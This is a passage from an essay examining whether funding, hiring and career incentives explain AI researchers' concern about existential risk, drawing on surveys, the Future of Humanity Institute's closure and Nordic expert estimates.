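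The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is weak evidence of a reputation trap. Philosophers who admired the institute's work might have been more patient with the paperwork, but that is a guess. The fundraising freeze does show the limits of private money, because the faculty could refuse funds that donors were willing to give. One of the institute's groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already become independent in 2021.

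### Whether alarm now pays

Some critics think incentives now push scientists toward speculative risk research. In Scientific American, the journalist Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that people in AI resent the attention to extinction, which they think crowds out other issues. According to the same article, AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and similar donors. Young researchers who fear AI can now find fellowships and jobs at institutes and on company safety teams. News of a resignation can reach millions of readers in a day. Companies may benefit too, because claims that a product could end the world may make it more attractive to buyers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

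The companies' interest is the easiest of these to test. If working for an AI company made people talk up the danger, industry researchers should name existential risk more often than academics do. Karanam found that 3% of each group named it, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much. Most industry researchers do not work for the few companies building the largest models, so the comparison cannot rule out that those companies' leaders talk up the danger as marketing. Coxon claims that senior people sound calmer in public than in private, which would suggest that they understate the danger, but this is one person's account, and nobody has recorded the private conversations.

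Hiring is a more serious problem. In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks (an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5), while academics leaned slightly towards agreeing (3.27). Safety researchers may know more, but institutes that recruit worried people and departments that avoid them would produce the same gap whether or not the danger is real. Agreement within either group is therefore weak evidence of who is right.

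Rewards for alarm cannot fully explain researchers' concern, since the AI Impacts surveys cover ordinary researchers who publish in the field. Few of them are likely to depend on donors who care about extinction, yet half gave extinction at least a 10% chance. Money probably affects who builds a career around this concern and how loudly they express it, but it has not produced agreement on what to do. In December 2024, 34% of researchers surveyed wanted faster AI progress and 34% wanted slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026 more than half of those in another survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks, but it came after a summer of incidents that researchers could examine for themselves.

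The penalty for speaking about AI risk has shrunk, at least for people with secure jobs. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050, and three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number. Doctoral students deciding whether to write a thesis on the subject still face a harder choice than the professors did. The new institutes might hire them, but their jobs would then depend on a handful of donors, and computer science departments would probably still expect them to have improved a benchmark.
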